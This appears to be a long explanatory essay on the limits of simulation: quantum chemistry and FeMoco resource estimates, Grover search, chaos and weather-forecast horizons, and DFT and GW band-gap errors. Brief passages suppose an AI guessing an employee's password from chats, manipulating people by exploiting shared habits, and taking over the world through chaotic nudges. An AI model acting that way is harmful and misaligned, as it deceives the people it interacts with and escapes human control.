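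The exact problem is to decide, given a list of interactions that each involve only a few particles, whether the ground-state energy lies below one value or above a slightly higher one. If it lies below the lower value, the ground state can serve as proof, since a quantum computer can measure its energy. Alexei Kitaev proved that the problem is QMA-complete by constructing interactions whose ground state records every step of a quantum computation. With Julia Kempe and Oded Regev, he later showed that it remains QMA-complete even when each interaction involves at most two particles.

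Most specialists therefore don't expect even a quantum computer to find every ground state efficiently. But Kitaev's proof relies on interactions that encode a computation, so it doesn't show that any particular molecule is hard. If a molecule quickly settles into its ground state in a flask, a quantum computer could find that state by simulating the process, which is a reason to think that many molecules aren't hard. The hardest systems would also fail to reach their ground states in the laboratory, as glass does.

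Another theorem concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a system's lowest energy and the next one up. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no program can determine, for every possible set of interactions, whether an infinite flat grid of quantum particles has a gap. They designed systems whose ground state encodes the run of a computer program and whose gap depends on whether that program ever stops. Turing had already proved that no general method can determine whether any given program stops.

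A molecule has a finite number of particles, so a large enough computer could in principle calculate its gap to any accuracy. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all infinite systems, and physicists can work out the gap of many particular ones. Physicists often predict how a bulk material behaves by simulating larger and larger samples and extrapolating. This can be dangerous, because in the systems Cubitt and his co-authors designed, a gap can appear or vanish at a size that no general method can predict.

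### What a quantum computer changes

In the early 1980s Richard Feynman suggested simulating quantum systems with a quantum machine. Its memory consists of qubits, two-state systems such as single ions. N qubits can hold a state with 2ᴺ amplitudes without storing each amplitude as a separate number. An electron with 1,000 possible positions takes ten qubits, so 200 qubits could hold the twenty-electron wave function that no ordinary memory could store.

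Lloyd showed in 1996 that such a machine could follow a system through time at polynomial cost, as long as each interaction involves only a few particles. Suppose the total energy is H = A + B, and the machine can apply A and B separately. It alternates between them in n short steps:

exp(−i(A + B)t/ħ) ≈ [exp(−iAt/nħ) × exp(−iBt/nħ)]ⁿ.

The two sides differ slightly because the order of the steps matters. In this simple version, the error is proportional to t²/n, so simulating twice the time to the same accuracy takes four times as many steps. N particles that interact in pairs contribute about N²/2 terms, so the work grows as a power of N.

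Measuring a quantum computer's N qubits gives only N bits, not the full wave function. Those bits describe one arrangement, drawn at random with probabilities set by the wave function. To estimate an average, a chemist has to repeat the run, and with simple sampling each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many repetitions.

Programmers usually use phase estimation to find a ground-state energy. The computer prepares a guess at the ground state and lets it evolve. A state with a definite energy has a phase that turns at a rate proportional to that energy, so measuring the rate gives the energy. The result is the ground-state energy with probability S², where S is the overlap between the guess and the true ground state, so the computer needs about 1/S² runs on average.

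An example from Kohn shows how quickly S can fall. If a guess for one ten-electron molecule has an overlap of 0.99, the corresponding guess for 100 separate copies has an overlap of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. For 1,000 copies the overlap is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, and phase estimation would take about 500 million runs. The same problem can arise in one large molecule with many parts. A chemist can avoid it by improving the guess for each part as the system grows, but only if they know how to make those improvements.

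### The dispute over exponential advantage

Many researchers have suggested that quantum computers would find ground states exponentially faster than classical ones. Lee and colleagues, who included quantum-computing researchers at Google and Amazon, looked for evidence of this in typical chemistry. The claim is true only if good guesses at the ground state are easy to prepare and every classical method takes exponential time.

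In a study of iron-sulphur clusters found in proteins, S² for the best simple guess fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about 10⁻⁷ for a cluster with eight. Phase estimation would then need around ten million runs.

They also tested a method that starts from an easier system in its ground state and slowly changes the interactions into the real ones. For a model of the smallest cluster, the estimated time varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting system. The method took less time than phase estimation only when the starting system already included almost all the interactions.

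Classical methods did better than the exponential claim assumes. For chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, the computation needed for an accurate coupled-cluster method grew almost in proportion to chain length. Lee and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of an exponential advantage across chemistry. They argued that a classical method that can find a good starting state may also be able to find the energy.

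They did not rule out an exponential advantage for particular molecules or a useful polynomial one in general. They also drew no conclusion about simulating chemical reactions as they happen, where growing entanglement makes a quantum advantage more likely. Even in those simulations, chemists can often treat the heavy nuclei classically. Chan, a co-author, adds that an advantage for ever larger systems may matter little, because chemists need only limited accuracy for molecules of limited size.

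### The iron–molybdenum cofactor

The usual test case is the FeMo cofactor, or FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, nine sulphurs, a molybdenum and a carbon. It is part of nitrogenase, the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers use two simplified models of it, with 54 and 76 orbitals. The larger corresponds to 152 qubits, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵ amplitudes.

In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the larger model's ground-state energy to within about 1.25 kilocalories per mole, which for years had seemed too hard for classical computers. They had recognised that the cluster has many competing states but each is fairly simple. From 78,750 initial arrangements of spins and charges, they selected 840, ranked those with a moderately accurate method, and applied methods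 that needed more computation to the best. Coupled-cluster and matrix-product calculations, which have different weaknesses, gave similar energies.

Their result relies on extrapolation, and no theory guarantees a limit on the error. The matrix-product calculations took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. Zhai and colleagues calculate that Frontier, an exascale supercomputer, could ideally do the same work in 46 seconds, and that it would need 23 hours for a calculation without extrapolation. They compare this with an estimate of 8.6 hours for a future quantum computer.

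The same insight would help a quantum computer. Zhai and colleagues' simple starting state has an overlap of about 0.45 with the group of states within a kilocalorie per mole of the ground state, so phase estimation would take a few runs instead of ten million.

Even an exact energy for this model would not explain how the enzyme works. The model leaves out many orbitals and the motion of the surrounding protein. When Zhai and colleagues added these with a method that needs less computation, three families of states remained close in energy. They ruled out one family using an earlier experiment in which researchers had labelled particular iron atoms.

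Estimates of the quantum hardware needed vary widely. Qubits make frequent errors, so designers spread each "logical" qubit over many physical ones and correct the errors during the calculation. According to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025), an older algorithm would need 111 logical qubits and about 10¹⁵ of the most demanding operations to simulate the smaller FeMoco model. Newer algorithms need 1,137 logical qubits but only 3.4 × 10⁸ such operations.

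The number of physical qubits needed depends on the hardware and on how long the user will wait. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (2026) minimises the number of qubits, while *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) uses far more to finish sooner. Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, assume cat qubits, a special type that their company, Alice & Bob, develops. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, assume trapped ions.

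| Estimate | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Denser Planar Surface Code* | 54 | 89,000 | About a month |
| *A Denser Planar Surface Code* | 76 | 167,000 | Under a month |
| *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* | 76 | 4.37 million | 8.7 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |
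| Koh and colleagues | 76 | 6 to 16 million | 1.4 days |

Kroell and colleagues' low figures require bit flips, one kind of error, to occur at a rate of only about 10⁻¹⁶. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹, the smaller model would take about 12,000 qubits. Kroell and colleagues treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing designs, not as a case of quantum advantage, because of Zhai and colleagues' result.

Koh and colleagues compared the costs of quantum and classical computers, optimistically assuming that a quantum machine with millions of qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour, the current price of one with 36. Classical computers were still cheaper for six of the seven systems they studied. For FeMoco, the quantum computer would break even at an hourly price between $721 and $12,114, depending on how they extrapolated the classical cost.

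A system's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. The break-even price was about $170 an hour for an iron–sulphur cluster with 36 orbitals, but 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals.

Koh and colleagues also found mistakes in published classical results for a cytochrome P450, one of a family of enzymes that break down many drugs. Some energies were as much as 20 kilocalories per mole too high because the matrix-product program had settled in the wrong state. In their own tests, such a program could meet strict convergence criteria and still be in the wrong state. They found the error by comparing two computational methods, without a laboratory measurement.

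### Error-corrected qubits in 2026

Existing machines are far from these requirements. Quantinuum's Helios, for example, has 98 physical qubits. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* reports that in October 2026 Quantinuum stored information in a logical qubit with about five errors per million rounds of correction. Hughes (2026) writes in *A new record in quantum error correction* that large error-corrected machines may therefore need far fewer qubits than researchers had thought.

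Quantinuum tested logical qubits made of 7, 19 and 37 physical qubits, and each increase in size cut the error rate about twelvefold. If that continued for six more steps, the error rate would fall to about two in a trillion. Each logical qubit would then need 271 physical qubits, so 100 logical qubits would need about 27,000. Quantinuum itself projects about 30,000 for an error rate of one in a trillion.

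Storing information is easier than computing with it. The Vanguard USA reports an error rate of about seven in 100,000 for a simple operation between two logical qubits. At that rate, a FeMoco calculation with 3.4 × 10⁸ operations would have about 24,000 errors. Helios can also hold only two logical qubits of the largest size.

Companies mean different things by a logical qubit, which makes their counts hard to compare. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, explains that Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms with a code that can detect errors but not correct them. In December, Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reported a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits that would take ordinary supercomputers years. The researchers couldn't check the answer on a supercomputer in a reasonable time, so they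 had to trust the error correction. The faster FeMoco algorithm needs about 16 times as many logical qubits.

### Searching with Grover's algorithm

A quantum computer can also speed up brute-force search, but much less than people often suppose. In 1996 Lov Grover published an algorithm that finds one correct item among M in about √M steps. It starts by giving every item the same amplitude, 1/√M. Each step reverses the sign of the correct item's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. At first, each step raises the correct item's amplitude by about 2/√M, and after roughly 0.8√M steps a measurement almost certainly finds that item. Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if the problem has no structure.

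There are 20ᴺ possible proteins of length N. Grover's algorithm can search them in about the square root of that many tests, 20^(N/2), so with the same number of tests it can search proteins twice as long as an ordinary computer can. In 10¹² tests, an ordinary computer could search every sequence of nine amino acids, and a quantum computer every sequence of 18.

The gain is smaller when many machines share the work, because the steps of Grover's algorithm must run in sequence. If P quantum computers each run T steps, they cover PT² candidates, compared with PT for ordinary machines. A million ordinary machines running 10¹² tests each could cover every chain of 13 amino acids. A million quantum computers running as many steps each could cover chains of 23, which is less than twice as long.

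Quantum computers are also slow. In the 8.7-hour FeMoco estimate, each logical operation takes 31 microseconds, so the machine performs 32,000 a second, compared with 10¹⁸ for an exascale computer. Suppose testing a candidate takes g operations on either machine. The quantum computer overtakes the exascale one only after about

g × 10¹⁸ / 32,000² seconds,

or 31 years multiplied by g. For a test of 1,000 operations, that is 31,000 years. A quantum computer a thousand times faster would need only 11 days, because the time falls with the square of its speed. But if each test were a one-microsecond protein simulation of 10¹⁷ operations, even the faster machine would need three trillion years to catch up.

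## Chaos and missing measurements

Even the fastest computer must be given a starting state before it can simulate a system forward. More processors, better algorithms and quantum computers help with limits of computation, where the answer follows from what the agent knows but takes too many steps to work out. They don't help with limits of information, where several answers fit everything the agent knows and only another measurement can rule any of them out.

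### The prediction horizon

Often a rough measurement is good enough. An engineer who misjudges the weight of a lorry by one percent will misjudge how far a bridge sags under it by about one percent too. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster knows the starting state to within δ, the error after a time t is roughly

δ × e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can accept. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon,

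T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every day (λ ≈ 0.69 per day) and the forecaster can accept an error a thousand times the initial one. The forecast horizon is then about ten days. Instruments ten times as accurate would add 3.3 days, and instruments a million times as accurate would add 20. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the horizon grows only logarithmically with measurement accuracy.

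Computing power does not appear in the formula. It matters while the model is crude, because a coarse grid or rounded numbers add errors. It can also reduce δ a little by combining many past measurements into a better estimate of the present state. Once the model is exact and all the information in the measurements has been used, a faster computer only produces the same forecast sooner, so an agent computing with the Sun's entire energy output would have the same horizon as one with a single exascale machine.

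### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analyses a simplified pinball table. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, with gaps of 5 centimetres between them. The ball leaves each disk at the same angle it arrived at, so school geometry is enough to calculate its path.

Now suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points whose angles differ by at least d/R, and they leave in directions that differ by twice as much. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

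L × 2d/R = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by five or more. An uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. With a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre, a player could predict about three bounces. A camera a million times as precise would add fewer than nine bounces to that.

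For a heavy ball, the quantum limit on precision is much finer than the width of an atom, which is where AI Impacts puts it. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum multiply to at least ħ/2, so fixing the position more exactly makes the velocity less certain. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, the best compromise leaves an uncertainty of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first bounce. This limit is ten million times finer than AI Impacts' but allows only about 22 bounces instead of 12, so the conclusion hardly changes. An atom's width is still a sensible practical limit, because the surfaces of the ball and the disks consist of vibrating atoms.

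A quantum simulation of the ball would face the same limit. The ball's wave function starts as a narrow packet, which follows the classical path and widens at the same rate as the uncertainty above. Eventually the packet covers the whole table, and the simulation gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

### Why weather forecasts have a limit

According to the horizon formula, forecasters could predict the weather as far ahead as they liked if their instruments were accurate enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better instruments can't extend forecasts indefinitely, because smaller errors in the atmosphere grow faster.

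A simplified version of the argument uses Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence, in which an eddy of size ℓ turns over in a time proportional to ℓ^(2/3). Suppose an error takes about one turnover time to spread to eddies of a given size from eddies half as large. If the largest eddies turn over in a time τ, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest after

τ × (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) ≈ 2.7τ.

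The sum is finite, so even perfect instruments could not extend the forecast beyond it. If the largest eddies are 1,000 kilometres across, all eddies smaller than one kilometre contribute only about one percent of the total. Measuring them would extend the forecast by very little, because tiny errors grow so fast at those scales. Meteorologists call this growth the butterfly effect.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. More recent simulations give a slightly higher limit. In one from 2019, reducing today's initial errors tenfold extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Models detailed enough to represent storm clouds gave limits of 17 days outside the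 tropics and more than 20 days within them. Vonich and Hakim also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms. The model illustrates why a limit might exist but can't be used to determine how long it is, as Lorenz later acknowledged.

### Forecasts learned from past weather

Until recently, the best weather forecasts all came from simulating the physics of the atmosphere. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also began issuing forecasts from AIFS, a neural network trained on past weather. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 percent lower than those of the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. AIFS also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better, though it tends to underestimate their strength. According to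 ECMWF, the version that produces a range of possible forecasts runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based model and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

These models learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists make by fitting a physics model to observations. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) recalls an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn how weather changes, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. People had mistaken a limit on one brute-force method for a limit on what the data could reveal.

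AIFS still needs a measured starting state, which it gets from ECMWF's physics-based system. When that system improved in 2026, the more accurate starting states made AIFS forecasts significantly worse until engineers retrained the network on them (ECMWF, 2026). AIFS had apparently adapted to the errors in the old ones. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes work on networks that forecast directly from observations, which would remove the need for the physics model but still require measurements.

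### The missing butterfly effect

Learned weather models forecast well even though they reproduce the fast early growth of small errors poorly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 forecasts from each of four learned models, including AIFS, all starting from the same day in June 2021. In all four, differences between the forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but small differences generally didn't grow fast enough at first. The clearest case was NeuralGCM, which combines a physics model with a neural network. At scales of about 400 kilometres, its forecasts began with unusually small differences, which should have grown quickly but did not. The other three models offered less of a test because their differences at that scale were already about as large as they could get.

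Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing error growth to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, another learned model, with different time steps. In the version with 24-hour steps, small errors grow slowly and forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grow much faster, as they do in a physics model, but forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so some of this drop may come from errors that the network itself adds at each step.

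Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simple mathematical system with slow and fast variables. Networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. They conclude that a coarse model can learn the average effect of small motions without inheriting their errors. If so, simulating the atmosphere in more detail could worsen forecasts of large weather systems.

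### Looking for a better starting state

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit using GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 start times in 2020, they searched for the starting state that would have produced the best forecast. Because they knew how the weather had turned out, they could calculate how each number in the starting state affected the forecast's error, adjust the numbers to reduce that error, and repeat. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in a measured starting state.

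The adjusted states reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim repeated the search with more precise arithmetic and up to 32 days of later weather. The resulting forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the originals for 33 days. The search needed the later weather, so nobody could have made these forecasts in advance. Vonich and Hakim presented the results as evidence that such starting states exist, and that the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than two weeks.

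But when they put the same starting states into Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment evidently made up for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim (2026) followed this up in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* by adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting state for 36 dates, again using the later weather. This reduced its forecast error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting state. Training just 1,536 extra numbers for each date, about 0.004 percent of the model's size, reduced the error on day ten by 71 percent. If such different corrections work about equally well, the success of one doesn't show where the original error lay.

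They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The resulting states reduced the error by 31 percent in GraphCast and 21 percent in Pangu-Weather. Part of the correction may therefore be real, although both models were trained on the same reanalysis and could share its errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit. Even if it does, a superintelligence that found the best starting state every day would forecast only about two weeks further ahead.

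### Facts that nobody recorded

Missing measurements can also prevent predictions about systems that aren't chaotic. titotal gives the example of a particular block of silicon. Even a physicist who could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly couldn't calculate the block's band gap, the range of energies its electrons can't have, without knowing its temperature, pressure and impurities, and whether its atoms form a regular crystal.

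titotal also imagines an AI system that chats with an employee for a week and then has one chance to guess his password. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ passwords of ten lower-case letters and digits. The system can do far better than pick one at random, because people favour some passwords over others and the chat reveals things such as the employee's native language. Bayes' rule gives the value of such clues:

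P(password | chat) = P(password) × P(chat | password) / P(chat).

If the employee would have been equally likely to write the same messages with any password, the last two terms cancel and the probability doesn't change. In titotal's example, the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which his parents adopted from someone else. The system can guess a popular cat name, but no amount of reasoning about the chat will improve that guess.

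An agent that can act has more options in both cases. It can measure the impurities in the silicon in a laboratory, and it may find the cat's name in a vet's records or by asking a relative. But looking for the name is gathering data, and measuring the silicon is the kind of laboratory work that simulation was supposed to replace.

### Predicting averages instead of paths

As with the pressure of a gas, many questions about a chaotic system concern averages rather than its exact path. Nobody can predict a pinball's twentieth bounce, but a computer can simulate millions of launches and work out how often the ball is still between the disks at that point.

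Heninger and Johnson accept this but describe two kinds of chaotic system in which it fails. In one kind, the averages themselves drift unpredictably. In the other, the system can settle into one of several long-term patterns, depending on how it starts. Averages also don't help much in deciding whether to evacuate a particular town before a storm. But in much of chemistry and engineering, the behavior of enormous numbers of molecules averages out, so chaos is a weak reason to expect simulation to fail there.

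Human behaviour is harder to simulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reports that chaos in networks of neurons typically amplifies errors within less than a second, so even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original. The paper concludes that an AI system could not manipulate people by testing messages on simulated copies of them. But con artists manipulate people without simulating them, by relying on habits that many people share, and an AI system could do the same.

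### Controlling a system or avoiding the chaos

An agent may not need a long forecast if it can keep intervening. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce, using the camera that is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. By the next bounce the uncertainty would be about half a millimetre, and the player could measure the position and correct it again. The player would then need to predict only one bounce ahead instead of twelve. Chaos also helps in one way, because a small nudge has a large effect. An agent can stabilise some unstable systems without measuring them. A rigid pendulum, for example, will balance upside down if a motor vibrates its pivot fast enough.

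But most control depends on continual measurement. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their methods daily as new uncertainties grew. A single nudge can't steer a system beyond its prediction horizon, because the agent doesn't know what the nudge will eventually do. AI Impacts therefore dismisses stories in which an AI system takes over the world through a chain of events it starts by making someone speak in a slightly different tone of voice. An agent that already has sensors and machinery in place can control a chaotic system, but it has to take more measurements to do so.

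A planner can also choose a route that avoids the chaos. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the disks as much as they can. Engineers similarly design bridges that don't sway in the wind, instead of predicting how they would sway. This is a strong reason to doubt that chaos would defeat all of a superintelligence's plans, since a superintelligence would choose plans that didn't depend on unpredictable events. This approach fails when the goal itself depends on a chaotic system, or when an opponent deliberately acts at random.

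Critics also object that humans face the same limits on prediction and have still built aircraft and developed vaccines, so chaos can't show that a machine would achieve little. AI Impacts makes a narrower claim, that chaos limits a superintelligence only in tasks like pinball, where neither people nor machines can plan beyond a few bounces among the disks. It compares pinball with two other games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can beat them at it, while in chess machines have been better than the best humans since 1997. AI Impacts itself doubts that people with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

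The objection succeeds against the idea that chaos would keep machines close to human ability. It is weaker as an argument that a superintelligence could do without experiments. People cope with chaos and unrecorded facts largely by measuring, and a superintelligence missing the same information would often have to measure too.

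## Approximations derived from theory

Even an agent with every measurement it needs can't solve Schrödinger's equation exactly for a block of silicon. Physicists and chemists can't either, so they derive simpler equations that leave out part of the physics. Each simplification lets them simulate larger systems but loses some accuracy.

### From a wave function to a density

The electron density gives the average number of electrons near each point in space. On a grid with ten points in each direction, it has 1,000 values however many electrons there are, while the wave function of salt's 28 electrons has 10⁸⁴. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of a system in its ground state determines, in principle, all its other properties. Density functional theory (DFT) relies on this result.

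To find the density, chemists imagine electrons that don't repel one another but have the same density as the real ones. They write the energy as

E = T + V + U + Eₓ꜀,

where T is the imaginary electrons' energy of motion, V their attraction to the nuclei, and U the electrical repulsion within the cloud of charge. Eₓ꜀, the exchange–correlation energy, covers everything else, including the tendency of real electrons to avoid one another. A program guesses a density, works out the average force it exerts, solves a separate equation for each electron, and adds up the results to get a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing. For N electrons, the work grows roughly as N³.

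DFT would be exact if anyone had a usable formula for Eₓ꜀. The simplest substitute is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats each point as part of a uniform gas of electrons with the density n found there:

Eₓ꜀ ≈ ∫ n ε(n) dV,

where ε(n) is the exchange–correlation energy per electron in such a gas. LDA therefore ignores how the density varies nearby and how distant electrons respond to one another. It misses the weak van der Waals attraction between two molecules whose electron clouds don't overlap, for example, because neither molecule changes the density inside the other.

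### Springs, charges and beads

Molecular dynamics usually leaves out the electrons altogether. It calculates the energy from a force field, a formula such as

E = Σ k(r − r₀)² + (bending and twisting terms) + Σ (a/r¹² − b/r⁶ + c q₁q₂/r).

The first sum treats each bond as a spring with stiffness k and natural length r₀. The last sum covers pairs of atoms that are not bonded. Its three terms represent the repulsion that keeps atoms from overlapping, the van der Waals attraction, and the electrostatic interaction between their charges q₁ and q₂. Chemists take the constants from measurements or quantum calculations, often DFT.

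In most force fields the charges never change, although real electrons shift when another molecule comes close. The bonds are modeled as springs that can't break. Stretching a carbon–carbon bond by one ångström takes about 300 kilocalories per mole in a typical force field, but breaking the real bond takes only about 90.

Coarse-graining goes further and merges several atoms into one bead, as in the models of the minimal cell. The correct energy W for a given arrangement of beads is an average over all the atomic arrangements that fit it:

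e^(−W/kT) ∝ ∫ e^(−E/kT) d(atom positions).

W changes with the surroundings and with the temperature T, which appears in this average, so beads that behave correctly in water at 300 kelvin may behave incorrectly at 350 kelvin or in oil. Merging atoms also smooths out the small bumps that slow real molecules down, so the beads drift too fast. A simulated microsecond may correspond to several real ones.

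### The band-gap problem

Electrons in a solid can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. The band gap of a semiconductor or insulator is the difference between the highest energy in its filled bands and the lowest in its empty ones. The gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asked how long a computer would need to predict the gap of an unfamiliar crystal to within one percent.

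titotal compared LDA with a more accurate method called GW, which calculates the effect of adding or removing an electron. An added electron pushes other electrons away, and this weakens its influence at a distance, an effect known as screening. G describes how the electron moves and W is the weakened force. The work grows as N⁴. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on 128 processor cores, and the two methods differ only in their exponents, the times are as follows.

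| Electrons | LDA | GW | GW with 10⁶ times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 6 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years | 1 week |

titotal did not work out the last column. The computer it assumes is not far-fetched, because 128 cores perform perhaps 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and five exascale machines would have a million times as much power if the program could keep them busy. But GW's own error would be the same after a week as after 19,000 years.

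titotal took the size of that error from a 2006 study by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*. LDA often gets gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. For gallium arsenide, with a measured gap of 1.52 electronvolts (eV), it gives 0.21. "One-shot" GW, which corrects the LDA result once, gives 1.29. The self-consistent version, which feeds the corrected result back in until it stops changing, gives 1.77. Reading from the study's graph, titotal put the self-consistent errors at 7 percent for calcium oxide, 11 percent for zinc oxide and 8 percent for diamond, and concluded that no practical method could guarantee one percent.

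### Where the errors come from

Part of diamond's error comes from the vibration of atomic nuclei, not from repulsion between electrons. Nuclei vibrate even at absolute zero, and van Schilfgaarde and colleagues note that this lowers diamond's gap by about 0.3 eV, an effect their calculation left out. Diamond's 8 percent error is about 0.44 eV, so the vibrations would explain roughly two-thirds of it. The researchers attributed most of the remaining error across their materials to omitting the attraction between electrons and the holes they leave behind, and predicted that a few extra terms would correct it.

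*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) tests a version with such terms, along with other forms of GW, against mBJ and HSE06, two of the best DFT approximations for band gaps. The table shows the results for the 94 materials that all the methods could handle. A negative mean error means that the calculated gaps were too small on average.

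| Method | Mean error (eV) | Mean absolute error (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| HSE06 | −0.68 | 0.82 |
| mBJ | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| One-shot GW, simplified screening | −0.13 | 0.46 |
| One-shot GW, full screening | +0.06 | 0.31 |
| Self-consistent GW | +0.56 | 0.60 |
| Self-consistent GW with electron–hole attraction | +0.13 | 0.30 |

The 2006 prediction was correct, since the extra terms halved the typical error. But the remaining error of 0.3 eV is about 5 percent of diamond's band gap and 20 percent of gallium arsenide's, so titotal's conclusion still holds.

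A more complete theory is not always more accurate. One-shot GW does well partly because two errors cancel. LDA's gaps are too small, which makes the screening too strong, while the usual GW formula makes it too weak. When Großmann and colleagues started the simplified version from PBE, a more refined form of DFT than LDA, the mean absolute error rose from 0.46 to 0.57 eV. *The GW compendium* (2019) reports that fully self-consistent GW, which goes further than the 2006 method, usually agrees less well with experiment than one-shot GW does. *All-electron Quasiparticle Self-consistent GW for Molecules and Periodic Systems* (2026), which used different software, found that the 2006 method overestimates gaps by about as much as one-shot GW underestimates them.

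Even the best method in the table is accurate partly by luck. It gives 5.64 eV for diamond, close to the measured 5.5 eV, but it leaves out the vibrations. Correcting for those alone, which Großmann and colleagues put at about 0.4 eV, would lower the result to about 5.24 eV and nearly double the error.

Extra computing power can still improve accuracy if it lets the agent switch to a better method. Großmann and colleagues used several million processor-hours, but their best method finished for only 101 of the 171 materials they tried, none with more than six atoms in its repeating unit. They also mention more advanced versions that would have taken too much computation to run on so many materials. For small molecules, chemists have a series of coupled-cluster methods that usually come closer to the exact answer at each step. With N orbitals, the work grows as N⁷ for the standard method and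 as N¹⁰ for a more accurate one. Moving between them takes about a million times the work for 100 orbitals, so a 10⁶ advantage in computing power could make that step feasible.

### Do better approximations exist?

A superintelligence might also invent a better method. titotal anticipated this reply and asked how anyone could be sure that it would, since mathematics limits the accuracy any method can achieve in a given time, and nobody knows where that limit lies for band gaps. Several readers thought it unlikely that human theorists had already reached the limit. One asked whether physicists would still be using GW after another century. A reader also argued that a machine could beat people without being perfect, just as Magnus Carlsen wins at chess without playing perfectly.

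Another reader pointed to AlphaFold's success with protein structures. titotal replied that this showed only that the limit for proteins was higher than people had thought, and that problems in different fields need not be equally hard.

Theorists have proved some limits of this kind. One example of the set cover problem is finding the smallest number of radio masts that reaches every village. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan with fewer than about ln n times the minimum number of masts for n villages, or about 14 times the minimum for a million villages. In DFT, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that a fast way to calculate the exact Eₓ꜀ for every system would also give a fast way to solve every problem in QMA. But both are worst-case results, so ordinary crystals may be easier.

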